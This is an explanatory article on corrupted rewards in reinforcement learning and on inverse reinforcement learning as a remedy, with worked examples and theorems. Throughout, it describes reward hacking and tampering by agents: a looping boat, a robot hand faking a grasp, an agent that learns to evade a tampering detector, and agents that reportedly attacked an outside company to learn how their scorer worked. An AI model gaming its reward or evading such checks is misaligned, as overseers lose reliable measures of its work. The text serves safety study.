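# Inverse reinforcement learning as a defence against corrupted rewards

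## Corrupted rewards and learning from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers a reward function from a record of how somebody acts. A reward function is a rule that scores situations by how good they are, and IRL looks for one under which the recorded actions make sense. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) define the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They suggest that the result could help scientists learn what a person or an animal is optimising, or give engineers a reward function for training a machine.

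The engineer's use of IRL matters for safety as well as convenience. In ordinary reinforcement learning (RL), an agent (a program or robot) receives a number, called the reward, at each step and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. The reward comes from a formula, a sensor or a human judge. If it stops matching what the designers wanted, the agent still tries to increase it. The behaviour of people who know the task is a second source of information about what the designers want, and IRL is a way to extract that information.

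### The robot in the shower

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a house robot that observes the maximum reward when it stands in the shower, because its reward sensor short-circuits there. Suppose the robot's owners want the kitchen clean.

A state is a description of the situation at one moment, such as which room the robot is in and how dirty the kitchen is. An action is something the robot can do in that state, such as scrubbing, driving to the bathroom or staying put. The reward function R assigns a number to each state. (Some writers assign the number to a state and action together, which makes little formal difference.) These are the main parts of a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical setting for RL. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines an MDP by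 five things: the set of states, the set of actions, the probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, the reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It names one action for each state or gives each action a probability. Following a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, and the agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected value of

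R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

With γ below 1, a reward now counts for more than the same reward later. The value of a state under a policy is this expected sum starting from that state.

Suppose a minute of cleaning in the kitchen is worth 0.6 to the owners, a minute in the shower is worth nothing, and γ is 0.9. A robot that starts in the kitchen and stays there collects 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6. A robot that starts there but leaves at once for the shower, where the broken sensor reads 1, collects 0.6 for the first minute and 0.9 × 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 9 after that, for a total of 9.6. Training on the sensor therefore produces a robot that stands in the shower, although its total reward on the owners' scale is only 0.6.

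The owners' scale is the true reward, the reward function that expresses what the designers or users want. The agent never sees it directly, only the observed reward, which here is the sensor's reading. That reading matches the true reward in the kitchen but not in the shower. A corrupted reward is an observed reward that differs systematically from the true one in some states. Everitt and colleagues model this with a function that can distort the reward differently in each state. Reward hacking is the resulting behaviour, in which an agent scores high on the observed reward without doing what its designers wanted.

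Corrupted rewards differ from noisy ones in that averaging may not correct them. Most RL methods allow for noise, because noisy readings scatter around the true reward and an agent that visits a state often enough can average out the errors. In the shower, the corrupted reading is 1 every time, so the average is also 1. Corruption can also cause large errors. Everitt and colleagues considered the natural assumption that the true and observed rewards never differ by more than some small amount, but rejected it because all of their opening examples violate it.

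### How observed and true reward come apart

Sometimes the only fault is in the formula for the reward. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), from the AI company OpenAI, describes a well-known case in which researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, but the researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim well enough. Their agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets again and again, timing each pass to catch them as they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players, despite catching fire, ramming other boats and driving the wrong way along the track.

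Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, trace the boat's behaviour to reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for steps towards a goal so that it learns faster. These extra rewards can change which policy is best, as they did for the boat. Rewarding only the outcome is hard too. In another of their examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. A fuller reward formula would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and the block to line up with the blue one, but a designer can easily forget such a condition. Better algorithms make the omission more serious, since a strong learner may find an intricate loophole that a weak one would miss.

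In the shower example, the reward formula may be correct, but the sensor that delivers the reward has short-circuited, so redefining "clean" would not help. Repairing the sensor would help if the owners knew about the fault, but they can't detect it from the observed reward, because a robot with a perfect score appears to be succeeding until somebody checks whether the kitchen is clean.

An agent can also interfere with the reward channel itself, which is often called wireheading. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats this as a special case of reward hacking that needs a different remedy. A better formula can close a loophole in the reward, but preventing tampering requires a design in which the agent does not control its reward signal and cannot gain control of it. The shower robot is a borderline case, because the fault is in the sensor but the robot's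 own movements trigger it. Krakovna and colleagues point out that any task specification exists in some physical form, such as a file on a computer or preferences in somebody's head, and that an agent working in the real world can potentially influence either. A navigation system could satisfy its users, and so earn a high reward, by giving good directions or by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents that attacked an outside company during a cyber evaluation in July 2026 seem to have done so mainly to learn how their scorer worked.

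The remaining source of corruption matters most for IRL, because it arises when the reward comes from people. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that watches its supervisor, systematically misinterprets what she does in a certain state as a wish to stay there, and concludes that the state is far more desirable than it is. In the flat, for example, one of the owners stands in the shower for ten minutes every morning. A robot that learns from her behaviour where it should be could end up under the water again, even though all its sensors now work correctly.

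People can also misread an agent's behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues recount an experiment in which human evaluators judged a simulated robot hand that was learning to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding it, and the reward was therefore wrong even though it came from human feedback. Any proposal to fix corrupted rewards by consulting people has to account for misreading in both directions.

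### From a person's behaviour to a trained agent

OpenAI's post on the boat suggests learning from demonstrations as a remedy. Nearly everyone who plays CoastRunners tries to complete the course, so an agent that learned from human players would try to complete it too. A demonstration is a sequence of states and actions recorded while someone, called the demonstrator, does the task. For a language model, it is a prompt and the answer a person wrote to it.

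Behavioural cloning trains a policy to copy the expert's recorded actions directly, without inferring a reward. A cloned driver that has learned to turn right at one junction may fail at junctions the expert never visited, as Gammelli and colleagues note. IRL might instead infer that the expert prefers fast roads with few stop signs, a preference that can still guide driving on a new street.

IRL also differs from preference-based RL, which *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as learning a reward from pairwise comparisons. In preference-based RL, a person compares two trajectories, or two answers from a language model, and marks the better one. IRL instead infers the reward from what people do when they carry out the task themselves.

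Using IRL as a defence against corrupted rewards involves five steps. A person acts, and somebody or something records the actions. A human model, an assumed rule linking a person's reward function to their actions, turns the record into evidence about reward. An algorithm then finds a reward function, called the inferred reward, that fits the evidence. Finally, an agent trains on the inferred reward in place of the sensor or alongside it. Many algorithms repeat the last two steps, adjusting the reward and retraining the policy until neither changes much.

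Suppose one of the flat's owners sets out to clean, and a camera records her walking from the hall past the bathroom and into the kitchen. The simplest human model assumes that she always takes the best action available, so whatever is in the kitchen must be worth at least as much to her as whatever is in the bathroom. The algorithm might then settle on a reward that ranks a clean kitchen above an occupied shower, and the robot trains on that reward. The false maximum doesn't affect the inference, because the evidence about the shower came from the owner's behaviour in the hall, not from the robot's reward sensor.

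Inferring a reward from demonstrations also helps when the learner and the demonstrator have different bodies. The robot has wheels and one arm, so its best way to clean a floor may look nothing like the demonstrator's. Copying her movements would be useless, but the robot can still pursue the same goal.

Each link can fail. The owner may demonstrate cleaning badly because she is tired, clumsy or in a hurry. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes suboptimal, and the features a learner works with inevitably miss things the expert cared about. The record fails in this second way if, for example, she avoids a corner because the floor there is wet, but the camera stores only her position. The learner then sees an unexplained dislike of the corner.

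The human model can be wrong in ways that more data will not fix. Random mistakes may cancel out over many recordings, but if a person errs in the same direction every time, a model that assumes competence will treat the result of the error as what the person wants. In the morning shower example, the owner makes no mistake, and the only error is the assumption that her time in the bathroom is evidence about the robot's job.

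Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, so the algorithm still has to select one even when the demonstrator is competent, the recording is complete and the model of the human is correct. If a person cleans the kitchen every evening, her behaviour fits equally well with a reward for clean surfaces and a reward for moving a sponge about. But a robot that maximises the second reward could go on moving the sponge all night.

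Training pushes an agent toward high scores wherever the reward function offers them, including in states that no demonstrator visited. The agent in the lagoon found a way to score well without finishing the race, and an agent that trains hard on an inferred reward can exploit flaws in that reward in the same way. OpenAI's post warned that reward functions extrapolated by a neural network can contain "unnatural" regions of high reward that match no reasonable real-world goal.

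## Why reward data cannot expose its own corruption, and what demonstrations add

Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent such as the shower robot cannot count on discovering a fault in its reward sensor from its own readings, unless something restricts how rewards can go wrong. They also showed what an agent gains when it can learn about one state while in a different one. Watching people provides some evidence of this kind, though less than one might hope.

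### The corrupt reward MDP

Their model, the corrupt reward MDP, is an MDP with finitely many states and actions, a true reward function R with values between 0 and 1, and one extra part. The extra part is a corruption function C, which takes a state and its true reward and returns the reward that the agent observes there:

R̂(s) = C(s, R(s))

In the kitchen the robot's sensor works, so C returns the true reward. In the shower C returns 1 whatever the true reward is. The mathematics is the same for faults with other causes. In the boat race C raises the reward along the loop in the lagoon, and for an agent that has hijacked its reward channel C changes the reward in every state that follows the hijacking.

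C is a fixed function, so revisiting a corrupt state does not help. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) instead assumes that an adversary replaces a portion of the reward samples with arbitrary values, while the rest come from the true distribution. A learner in that setting can revisit a state to collect more true samples and offset the false ones.

The agent knows neither the true reward R nor the corruption C. Everitt and colleagues model this with a class of possible worlds, each with its own true reward and corruption, and the agent knows only that it is in one of them. They measure performance by regret, which is how much less undiscounted true reward the agent collects over t steps than the best policy for that world would have collected. Worst-case regret is the largest regret the agent has in any world of the class, so an agent can do well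 in most worlds and still have a high worst-case regret because of one.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

Theorem 11 of the paper shows that if the class contains every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function, then any policy's worst-case regret is at least half of the highest worst-case regret that any policy could have. Everitt and colleagues call it a No Free Lunch theorem, after results in optimisation showing that no method beats the others without some assumption about the problem.

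The proof pairs up worlds that look the same to the agent. For any world, it constructs a second one by replacing each state's true reward x with 1 − x. It then changes the corruption function so that a true reward of 1 − x produces the same observed reward that x did in the first world. Each state therefore has the same observed reward in both worlds, so an agent has the same experiences and behaves the same way in both.

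In the flat, the sensor reads 0.6 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower. The familiar explanation is that the true reward is 0.6 in the kitchen and 0 in the shower. In the flipped world, the true reward is 0.4 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower, so the shower reading is correct and the kitchen reading is wrong. A robot that stays in the kitchen loses nothing in the first world and 0.6 a minute in the second. For one that stays in the shower, the losses are reversed. A robot that splits its time evenly loses 0.3 a minute in both worlds, and no policy has a smaller worst-case loss.

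The general argument takes a few lines. Let G be the total true reward that some policy collects over t steps in the first world. In the flipped world it collects t − G, because the two true rewards add up to 1 at each step. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could collect in the first world. The best possible total in the flipped world is then t − m. So the policy's two regrets are:

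- M − G in the first world
- (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the flipped world

The two regrets add up to M − m for any policy, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. M − m is also the largest possible regret in the first world, since it is the regret of a policy that collects the lowest total. Applying the argument to the world in which M − m is greatest gives the theorem.

Everitt and colleagues do not find the result surprising. If the corruption can take any form, the observed reward has no connection with the true one, and a robot that gives up the shower to bake cakes has no more reason to trust the reward for cakes than the reward for the shower. But the theorem is useful for judging proposals, because it shows that any claim that an agent can withstand corrupted rewards relies on an assumption about the corruption, which can then be examined.

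### When only a few states are corrupt

The natural assumption is that the reward is correct in most states. Everitt and colleagues suppose that the designers have made some states safe, such as those where the agent is back in the laboratory and engineers have made virtually certain that its reward is correct. The remaining states are risky, and at most q of them are corrupt.

Everitt and colleagues also make the environment easy for the agent. It can reach every state and stay in any state for as long as it likes, and high rewards are common. At least half of the risky states have a true reward of 1/2 or more, with matching conditions for other thresholds. Everitt and colleagues concede that real problems seldom let an agent stay wherever it likes, but they include the assumption partly because a failure under such favourable conditions is more informative.

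Two idealised agents then face the problem. Each starts with a probability for every possible world and updates these probabilities as it observes rewards. The RL agent maximises expected observed reward. The CR (corrupt reward) agent maximises expected true reward and uses the observed reward only as evidence. The CR agent looks much more sensible, because it would have no reason to go to the shower if it came to believe that the reading there was false.

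Theorem 16 shows that the CR agent can do just as badly. Even with only two corrupt states, there is a class of worlds that meets all the assumptions above and in which the average regret of both agents approaches 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of risky states.

The construction works like this for a building with ten rooms, all of them risky. The robot can go from any room to any other, and it reads rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. After visiting every room, it settles in the one it calculates has the highest expected true reward, say the room that reads 1.0. Suppose that room is really worth 0.1, the room that reads 0.1 is really worth 1.0, and the other eight readings are correct. The robot gets the same readings as before, so it settles in the same room and collects 0.1 a minute, while a robot that knew the truth would collect 1.0. The first robot's regret is 0.9 a minute,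 or 1 − 1/10.

A different prior might lead the robot to choose another room, but a similar world exists for whichever room it chooses. Rarer corruption does not help either. With a thousand rooms and still only two corrupt ones, the regret rises to 0.999.

The theorem concerns the worst world in the class, so an agent that correctly considers that world unlikely may still do well on average. The theorem also requires some state to be strictly best once the agent has seen everything, though nearly every prior meets that condition. It does show that treating reward as evidence about something else is not enough to make an agent safe. This matters for IRL because Everitt and colleagues regard cooperative IRL, in which a person and a learner act together in the same environment, as one way to build something like the CR agent. Any protection IRL gives against corruption must therefore come from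 the data it adds.

When no better data is available, they suggest quantilisation, in which the agent picks at random among all the states whose observed reward passes some threshold. This works well if those states greatly outnumber the corrupt ones.

### Evidence about a state from somewhere else

According to "Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel", ordinary RL is vulnerable to corrupted rewards because an agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state. A robot whose reward sensor breaks in the shower can read the shower's reward only there, so no other reading can contradict the false one.

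Decoupled feedback is evidence about one state's reward that the agent can receive while in another. Formally, an agent in state s receives a randomly chosen state s′ and a reward reading for s′ as it appears from s. The reading is blank if s offers no evidence about s′. Ordinary RL is the special case in which every reading is blank except the one for the agent's current state.

A person's actions can supply such readings. If a robot in the hall watches the owner pass the bathroom on her way to the kitchen, it learns something about both rooms while its sensor is dry.

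In the decoupled model, "corrupt" has a slightly different meaning, since a corrupt state is one *from which* the agent's readings may be wrong, whichever state they are about. A short circuit in the shower can distort everything the robot perceives while it stands there, but not what it perceives from the hall. The limit of q corrupt states now applies to these viewpoints. Everitt and colleagues think this is a natural assumption for faulty sensors, because a sensor fault depends on where the agent is, not on what it is looking at.

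Their Example 18 shows the difference in a world with two states, s₁ and s₂. Each has a true reward of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one state is corrupt. An ordinary RL agent reads 0 in s₁ and 1 in s₂. An agent with decoupled feedback gets a reading for both states from each state, and it always reads 0 for s₁ and 1 for s₂. Before any readings, four true reward functions are possible. For each one, the table lists the states that would have to be corrupt for it to fit the readings.

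| True reward of (s₁, s₂) | Ordinary RL | Decoupled feedback |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | none: survives | none: survives |
| (0, 0) | s₂: survives | both: ruled out |
| (1, 1) | s₁: survives | both: ruled out |
| (1, 0) | both: ruled out | both: ruled out |

The RL agent is left with three hypotheses and can't tell whether s₂ is worth visiting. The agent with decoupled feedback has only one hypothesis left, because any other true reward would mean the readings from both states were wrong, and at most one state is corrupt.

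Theorem 19 turns this into a general condition. An agent can learn the true reward function, in a finite expected number of steps, if each state s′ meets at least one of two requirements:

- the agent can judge s′ from some state that it knows to be safe
- the agent can judge s′ from more than 2q states, when at most q states are corrupt

One safe viewpoint is enough because the agent can trust what it reads there. The second requirement works by majority vote. Suppose that at most three rooms are corrupt and that the robot can judge the shower from seven. At least four of its readings are then correct, and they all agree because there is only one true value. They outnumber the false readings even if those also agree with one another. With six rooms, the vote could split three to three, and the robot could not break the tie.

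Example 18 does not meet this requirement, because it has two viewpoints and the theorem requires three. The agent succeeds only because its two sets of readings happen to match. If they had differed, it would have known that one state was corrupt but not which.

Each room gives the robot only one vote, however many readings the robot takes there. Still, an agent can sometimes manage with fewer viewpoints than the theorem requires. If a reading from the bathroom contradicts one from a known-safe room, the robot can discard every reading it took from the bathroom, and fewer of the remaining rooms can then be corrupt.

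The proof that the learning takes finite time is much less practical than the vote. It assumes an agent that wanders at random until it has seen every state from every viewpoint, which takes at most 4D × |A|^(2D) × |S|³ steps in expectation. Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and D is the expected travel time, by the best route, between the two states that are hardest to get between. With ten states, four actions and D equal to 3, the bound is about 49 million steps. An agent that explored more deliberately would presumably need far fewer, but the theorem does not guarantee fast learning.

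Theorem 20 shows that the CR agent, which did badly with only reward data, has average regret that falls to zero under the conditions of Theorem 19. Another policy achieves this by exploring until it knows the true reward and then running a standard learning algorithm. The CR agent maximises expected true reward across all the worlds it considers possible, so its expected regret cannot exceed that policy's. Since it gives every world some probability, a lasting loss in any one of them would eventually push its expected regret above the other policy's. The agent has the same aim as in Theorem 16 and differs only in the data it receives.

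### How much a person's actions add

Everitt and colleagues check whether four sources of evidence meet the condition in Theorem 19. Ordinary RL meets it only when there is no corruption, because the agent can observe each state's reward only from that state.

Human actions do better, but the learner sees only what the person does in the present situation, which is mostly informative about states a few steps away. If as many as two rooms may be corrupt, the robot needs evidence about the shower from five rooms. It can learn something from the owner's choices in the hall, but her choices at her desk or by the front door may have no bearing on the shower, so it could easily fall short of five.

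Stories are a richer source. Riedl and Harrison proposed in 2016 that an agent could learn what people value from novels, films, news reports and fairy tales. A story can describe almost any state, and an agent can hear one almost anywhere, so it can learn about a given state from many others. Stories can also be corrupted. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that finds a state in which it hears only stories about its own greatness, but stories heard in enough other states could outweigh those.

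The last source is an occasional, careful human evaluation of a particular situation. If the agent can receive these evaluations in the laboratory, it can learn from one safe place about every state the evaluators consider. In the flat, the robot could ask somebody in the kitchen how good it is to stand in the shower.

The paper's abstract is more encouraging about IRL than this comparison, listing it among the kinds of richer data with which systematic sensory errors "may sometimes be completely managed". In the body of the paper, Everitt and colleagues conclude that RL and IRL are both unlikely to be complete solutions, while stories and evaluations can be, under fairly realistic assumptions. In the conference version, they call IRL a borderline case, and their summary table lists the true reward as learnable in most realistic contexts from stories and evaluations, "but not in IRL". They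 also construct an example in which a learner that misperceives a person's action in one state permanently prefers the wrong state, although they note that such an example requires more setup for IRL than for RL.

It is less clear how far this verdict applies to IRL in general. The longer version of the paper makes the argument about cooperative IRL, while the conference version makes it about IRL without that qualifier. Both assume that the learner watches a person live, from the learner's current state. Much IRL uses recordings instead. Before ever entering the bathroom, the robot could study a month of footage of the owner, recorded by a camera that engineers had tested. The robot's later position would then not affect the evidence, and the footage would be much more like a laboratory evaluation than a glimpse from the hall. So the objection about nearby states seems to apply more to learning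 from live observation than to learning from demonstrations collected beforehand.

Recordings are also limited, because they inform the learner only about choices the demonstrator faced. If nobody in the flat ever has a reason to choose between cleaning the oven and standing in the shower, no amount of footage will show the learner how the two compare.

Theorem 19 also does not directly cover any form of IRL. It assumes that the agent observes a number for each state, whereas a human action supports only a comparison, and only to the extent that different reward functions would have led to different actions. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they worked out informally which states a person's actions inform the learner about, and they list a precise condition for cooperative IRL as an open question. Their conclusion about human actions is therefore a reasoned judgement that the theorem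 does not prove.

They recommend combining sources of information about reward, as people do when they learn values from pleasure and pain, from watching others, from stories and from their parents' judgements. An agent that did the same would have more viewpoints on each state, and would meet the theorem's conditions more easily.

All of this depends on the errors being tied to places. The vote works because a fault in the shower doesn't affect what the robot observes from the hall, but a mistake in the demonstrator's behaviour affects what it infers everywhere. Suppose the owner wants a clean kitchen but is always too tired to wash up, and the robot assumes she does what she thinks best. It will conclude that she doesn't mind dirty plates whether it watches from the kitchen, the hall or the sofa, and it will reach the same conclusion from a perfect recording. A majority vote can't correct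 this error because every vote contains it.

In the theorem's terms, every viewpoint is then corrupt, so no state is safe and the number of viewpoints can never exceed 2q. Everitt and colleagues observe that an agent cannot distinguish a world with no corruption from one in which every state is corrupt in a consistent way, which restates the No Free Lunch theorem. They suggest that irrational behaviour needs different assumptions from those they use for faulty sensors.

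### Later work on corrupt feedback

An agent without evidence from other sources can still escape the No Free Lunch theorem if its designers know more about the corruption. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the true reward changes smoothly from one state to the next, while corruption makes the observed reward jump. Rewards observed in neighbouring states can then partly replace decoupled feedback. For example, a reading of 1 in the shower looks suspicious if the reading on the bath mat is close to 0. The paper proves that the problem is solvable when the corruption is spiky enough and gives an algorithm that detects the corrupt states, after which any common RL method can learn the best policy. In two simple simulated grid worlds, this approach found both the corrupt states and the best policy.

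The smoothness assumption suits some tasks better than others. True rewards can also jump, for instance when somebody puts away the last clean plate, and a detector that relies on smoothness could wrongly flag the jump as a fault.

*Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) puts language models in the corrupt reward setting and gives each one a single verified record as its richer data. The paper also reports that a model can correctly explain what it should do and still pursue the immediate reward, a pattern earlier researchers had found in simpler tasks. Theorem 20 covers an ideal agent that makes full use of its evidence, but a real system may fail to do so even when its evidence is adequate.

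An agent can also cause the corruption itself, which *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) calls reward tampering. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) extends the corrupt reward MDP so that the corruption function acts on any feedback a person gives, including demonstrations. It also introduces a simulated 3D world in which the agent receives each feedback value as the distance between two blocks and can change that value by pushing them.

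*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) tested a practical form of decoupled feedback in that world. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks a supervisor to score the other, and learns only from that score. The paper assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the score whichever action the agent asks about. Suppose the agent pushes a block and this raises the next score by 10. The agent chose which action to ask about independently of the push, so the extra 10 goes to "push the block" only as often as the policy already picks that action. On average, the bonus favours no action and doesn't affect what the agent learns.

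In the main task, the agent collected apples and could open a door to reach a larger apple. Ordinary RL agents tampered in 78 percent of episodes and earned an average true return of 1.0. With decoupled approval, agents using one learning algorithm tampered in 6 percent of episodes and earned 13.7, while agents using another tampered in 12 percent and earned 11.9. An agent that received its true reward through a secure channel also tampered in 6 percent of episodes, presumably by bumping into the blocks, and earned 14.8.

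Decoupling was responsible for only part of the improvement. Agents that learned from approval scores for the actions they actually took, without decoupling, already tampered much less than ordinary RL agents, at 18 and 26 percent. Uesato and colleagues attribute this to short-sightedness, since an agent that maximises immediate approval has no reason to set up future chances to tamper. The approval scores also came from a network trained on the true rewards, whereas a real application would rely on people. Decoupling also protects against tampering only if the bonus is the same for every question. If an assistant flattered its user until she approved of flattery in particular, flattery would get a larger bonus than other actions, and the bonus would no longer cancel out. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic forms of corruption do not satisfy this assumption.

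Another defence is to train a separate network to detect and penalise tampering. In one experiment, the detector cut short 98 percent of episodes with an agent it had not encountered before. But an agent trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered in 84 percent of episodes.

Two other agents in the same experiments simply imitated a demonstrator's actions. With demonstrations from a secure channel, they earned a return of 14.0, close to the best result in the study. They did significantly worse when the demonstrations reached them through the movable blocks. Uesato and colleagues attribute this largely to how they built the blocks.

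## How a reward is inferred from demonstrations

The two imitating agents in Uesato and colleagues' experiments copied a demonstrator's actions without modelling the reasons for them. IRL needs a model of how the human chooses actions. The earliest methods used the simplest one, which assumes that the demonstrator always takes the best action available.

### Which rewards make the behaviour optimal

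*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* starts with a learner that knows the demonstrator's whole policy and where each action leads. If she acts optimally, the states her action leads to must be worth at least as much, on average, as the states any other action leads to. Write a₁ for her action in state s, and V for the value of each state under her policy. Then for every state s and every other action a,

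Σ p(s′ | s, a₁) V(s′) ≥ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where each sum runs over the possible next states s′. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives this from the definition of an optimal policy. The reward for the present state drops out, since she receives it whatever she does next.

The values depend on the unknown reward, so one more step is necessary. Let R be the list of rewards, one for each state, and let P₁ be the table of transition probabilities under her policy. A state's value is its own reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so V = R + γP₁V, which gives V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. Putting this into the inequality leaves a condition on the reward alone:

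(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here Pₐ is the table for an alternative action, and the condition must hold for every alternative and in every state.

Suppose that the flat has only a hall, a kitchen and a shower, that anyone who enters the kitchen or the shower stays there, and that γ is 0.9. Each of those two rooms is then worth ten times its reward per minute. If the owner walks from the hall to the kitchen, the inequality reduces to R(kitchen) ≥ R(shower). The robot's sensor violates this inequality because it reads 0.6 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower, so the two readings cannot both be right if the owner is acting optimally.

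The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that because the condition is linear in R, a computer can search for a solution by linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints. But a reward of zero everywhere always satisfies the condition, so the learner needs another criterion for choosing a reward. Ng and Russell preferred rewards under which the demonstrator's choices beat the alternatives by a wide margin.

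The method handles inconsistent behaviour badly. If the owner goes to the kitchen on most days and to the shower on others, the method has to treat both choices as optimal, which is possible only if the two rooms are equally good. A single lapse can therefore override everything her other choices implied.

### Matching what the demonstrator achieves

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) looked for a policy that would do well on the right reward without having to identify that reward. Their main example was driving. Both could drive, but they doubted that they could write down a reward function for driving well, because they would have to specify exactly how to weigh a safe following distance against speed, lane changes and so on.

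"Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning" assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features, R(s) = w · φ(s). Each feature in φ is a number between 0 and 1 that describes the state, such as whether the car is in the middle lane or has just hit another car. The learner knows the features but not the weights w. The demonstrator tries to maximise this reward but may not succeed.

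For any policy π, the feature expectations μ(π) are the expected discounted totals of each feature along a trajectory. Since the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value of a policy is the same weighted sum of its feature expectations, w · μ(π). Now compare a learner's policy π with the demonstrator's, whose feature expectations are μ_E. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖

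For any weights of length at most 1, the two policies differ in value by no more than the distance between their feature expectations, so the learner doesn't need to know which weights are correct.

In the flat, the features might be "in the kitchen" and "in the shower". The owner enters the kitchen after one minute, so her kitchen total is 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. A robot that takes two minutes has a total of 8.1. Neither enters the shower. The robot's reward can fall short of hers by at most 0.9, whatever the two rooms are worth. The kitchen is really worth 0.6 a minute to the owners, so the robot falls short by 0.54.

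To find such a policy, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
2. Train a new policy on those weights.
3. Measure the new policy's feature expectations and add it to the list, stopping when the margin is small enough.

The designers can then inspect the policies and pick one, or the algorithm can mix them so that their average feature expectations come close to the demonstrator's.

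The number of demonstrations this requires depends on the number of features, k, not on the number of states. To come within ε of the demonstrator's value with probability 1 − δ, 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ) demonstrations are enough. This formula is conservative. It gives about 19,000 demonstrations for 15 features, a γ of 0.9, and a shortfall of at most 1 with 95 percent confidence. Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator also had 15 features, but they used one two-minute drive for each style they wanted the algorithm to learn.

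Judging by eye, the algorithm reproduced all five driving styles, including one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible. It has no standard of good driving other than the demonstrator's. The learned weights mostly made sense too, but the guarantee covers the policy, not the weights. For a driver who stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars, the weight on collisions was 0.009, which slightly rewarded crashing. This did little harm while the lane dominated the score, but it would be out of place in a reward meant for reuse.

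### A rule that allows for mistakes

A learner that expects mistakes can go further and ask how likely the observed behaviour would be under each possible reward. The usual rule for this is the Boltzmann model. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses a with probability

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b))

where the sum covers every available action b. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably she picks the better option. At zero she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches the perfect demonstrator of the earliest methods. Under this rule, costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones.

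*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to derive formulas of this kind in the study of human choice. In the first, a person perceives each option's reward with a random error and picks the option that looks best. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a bell-like curve, this produces the exponential form. In the second, the person gives up some reward because departing from her default habits is difficult, for instance because she can process only so much information. Neither derivation shows that real people behave this way, and a learner with the wrong β or the wrong rule can draw the wrong conclusion.

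Ramachandran and Amir used the rule to develop Bayesian IRL in 2007. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, this was the first IRL method to use a likelihood of this form. The learner starts with a prior probability for each reward function, multiplies it by the probability of the demonstrations under that reward function, and rescales the products to add up to 1. The result is the posterior probability of each reward function given the demonstrations.

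Suppose a person with a joystick steers the shower robot from the hall to either the kitchen or the shower. One hypothesis gives the kitchen a reward of 1 and the shower 0, and the other reverses them. The prior odds are even, β is 2, and each choice counts only for the reward of the room it leads to. Under the kitchen hypothesis, the probability that the person steers to the kitchen is

e² / (e² + e⁰) = 7.39 / 8.39 ≈ 0.88

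Under the shower hypothesis, the probability of a kitchen choice is 1 / 8.39, or about 0.12. Each kitchen choice multiplies the odds in favour of the kitchen hypothesis by e², or 7.39. Starting from even odds, three kitchen choices give odds of about 403 to 1, a probability of 99.75 percent. If the person then steers once to the shower, the odds fall to about 55 to 1, which still strongly favours the kitchen hypothesis.

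The broken sensor never enters this calculation, so a week of false readings from the shower would leave the odds unchanged.

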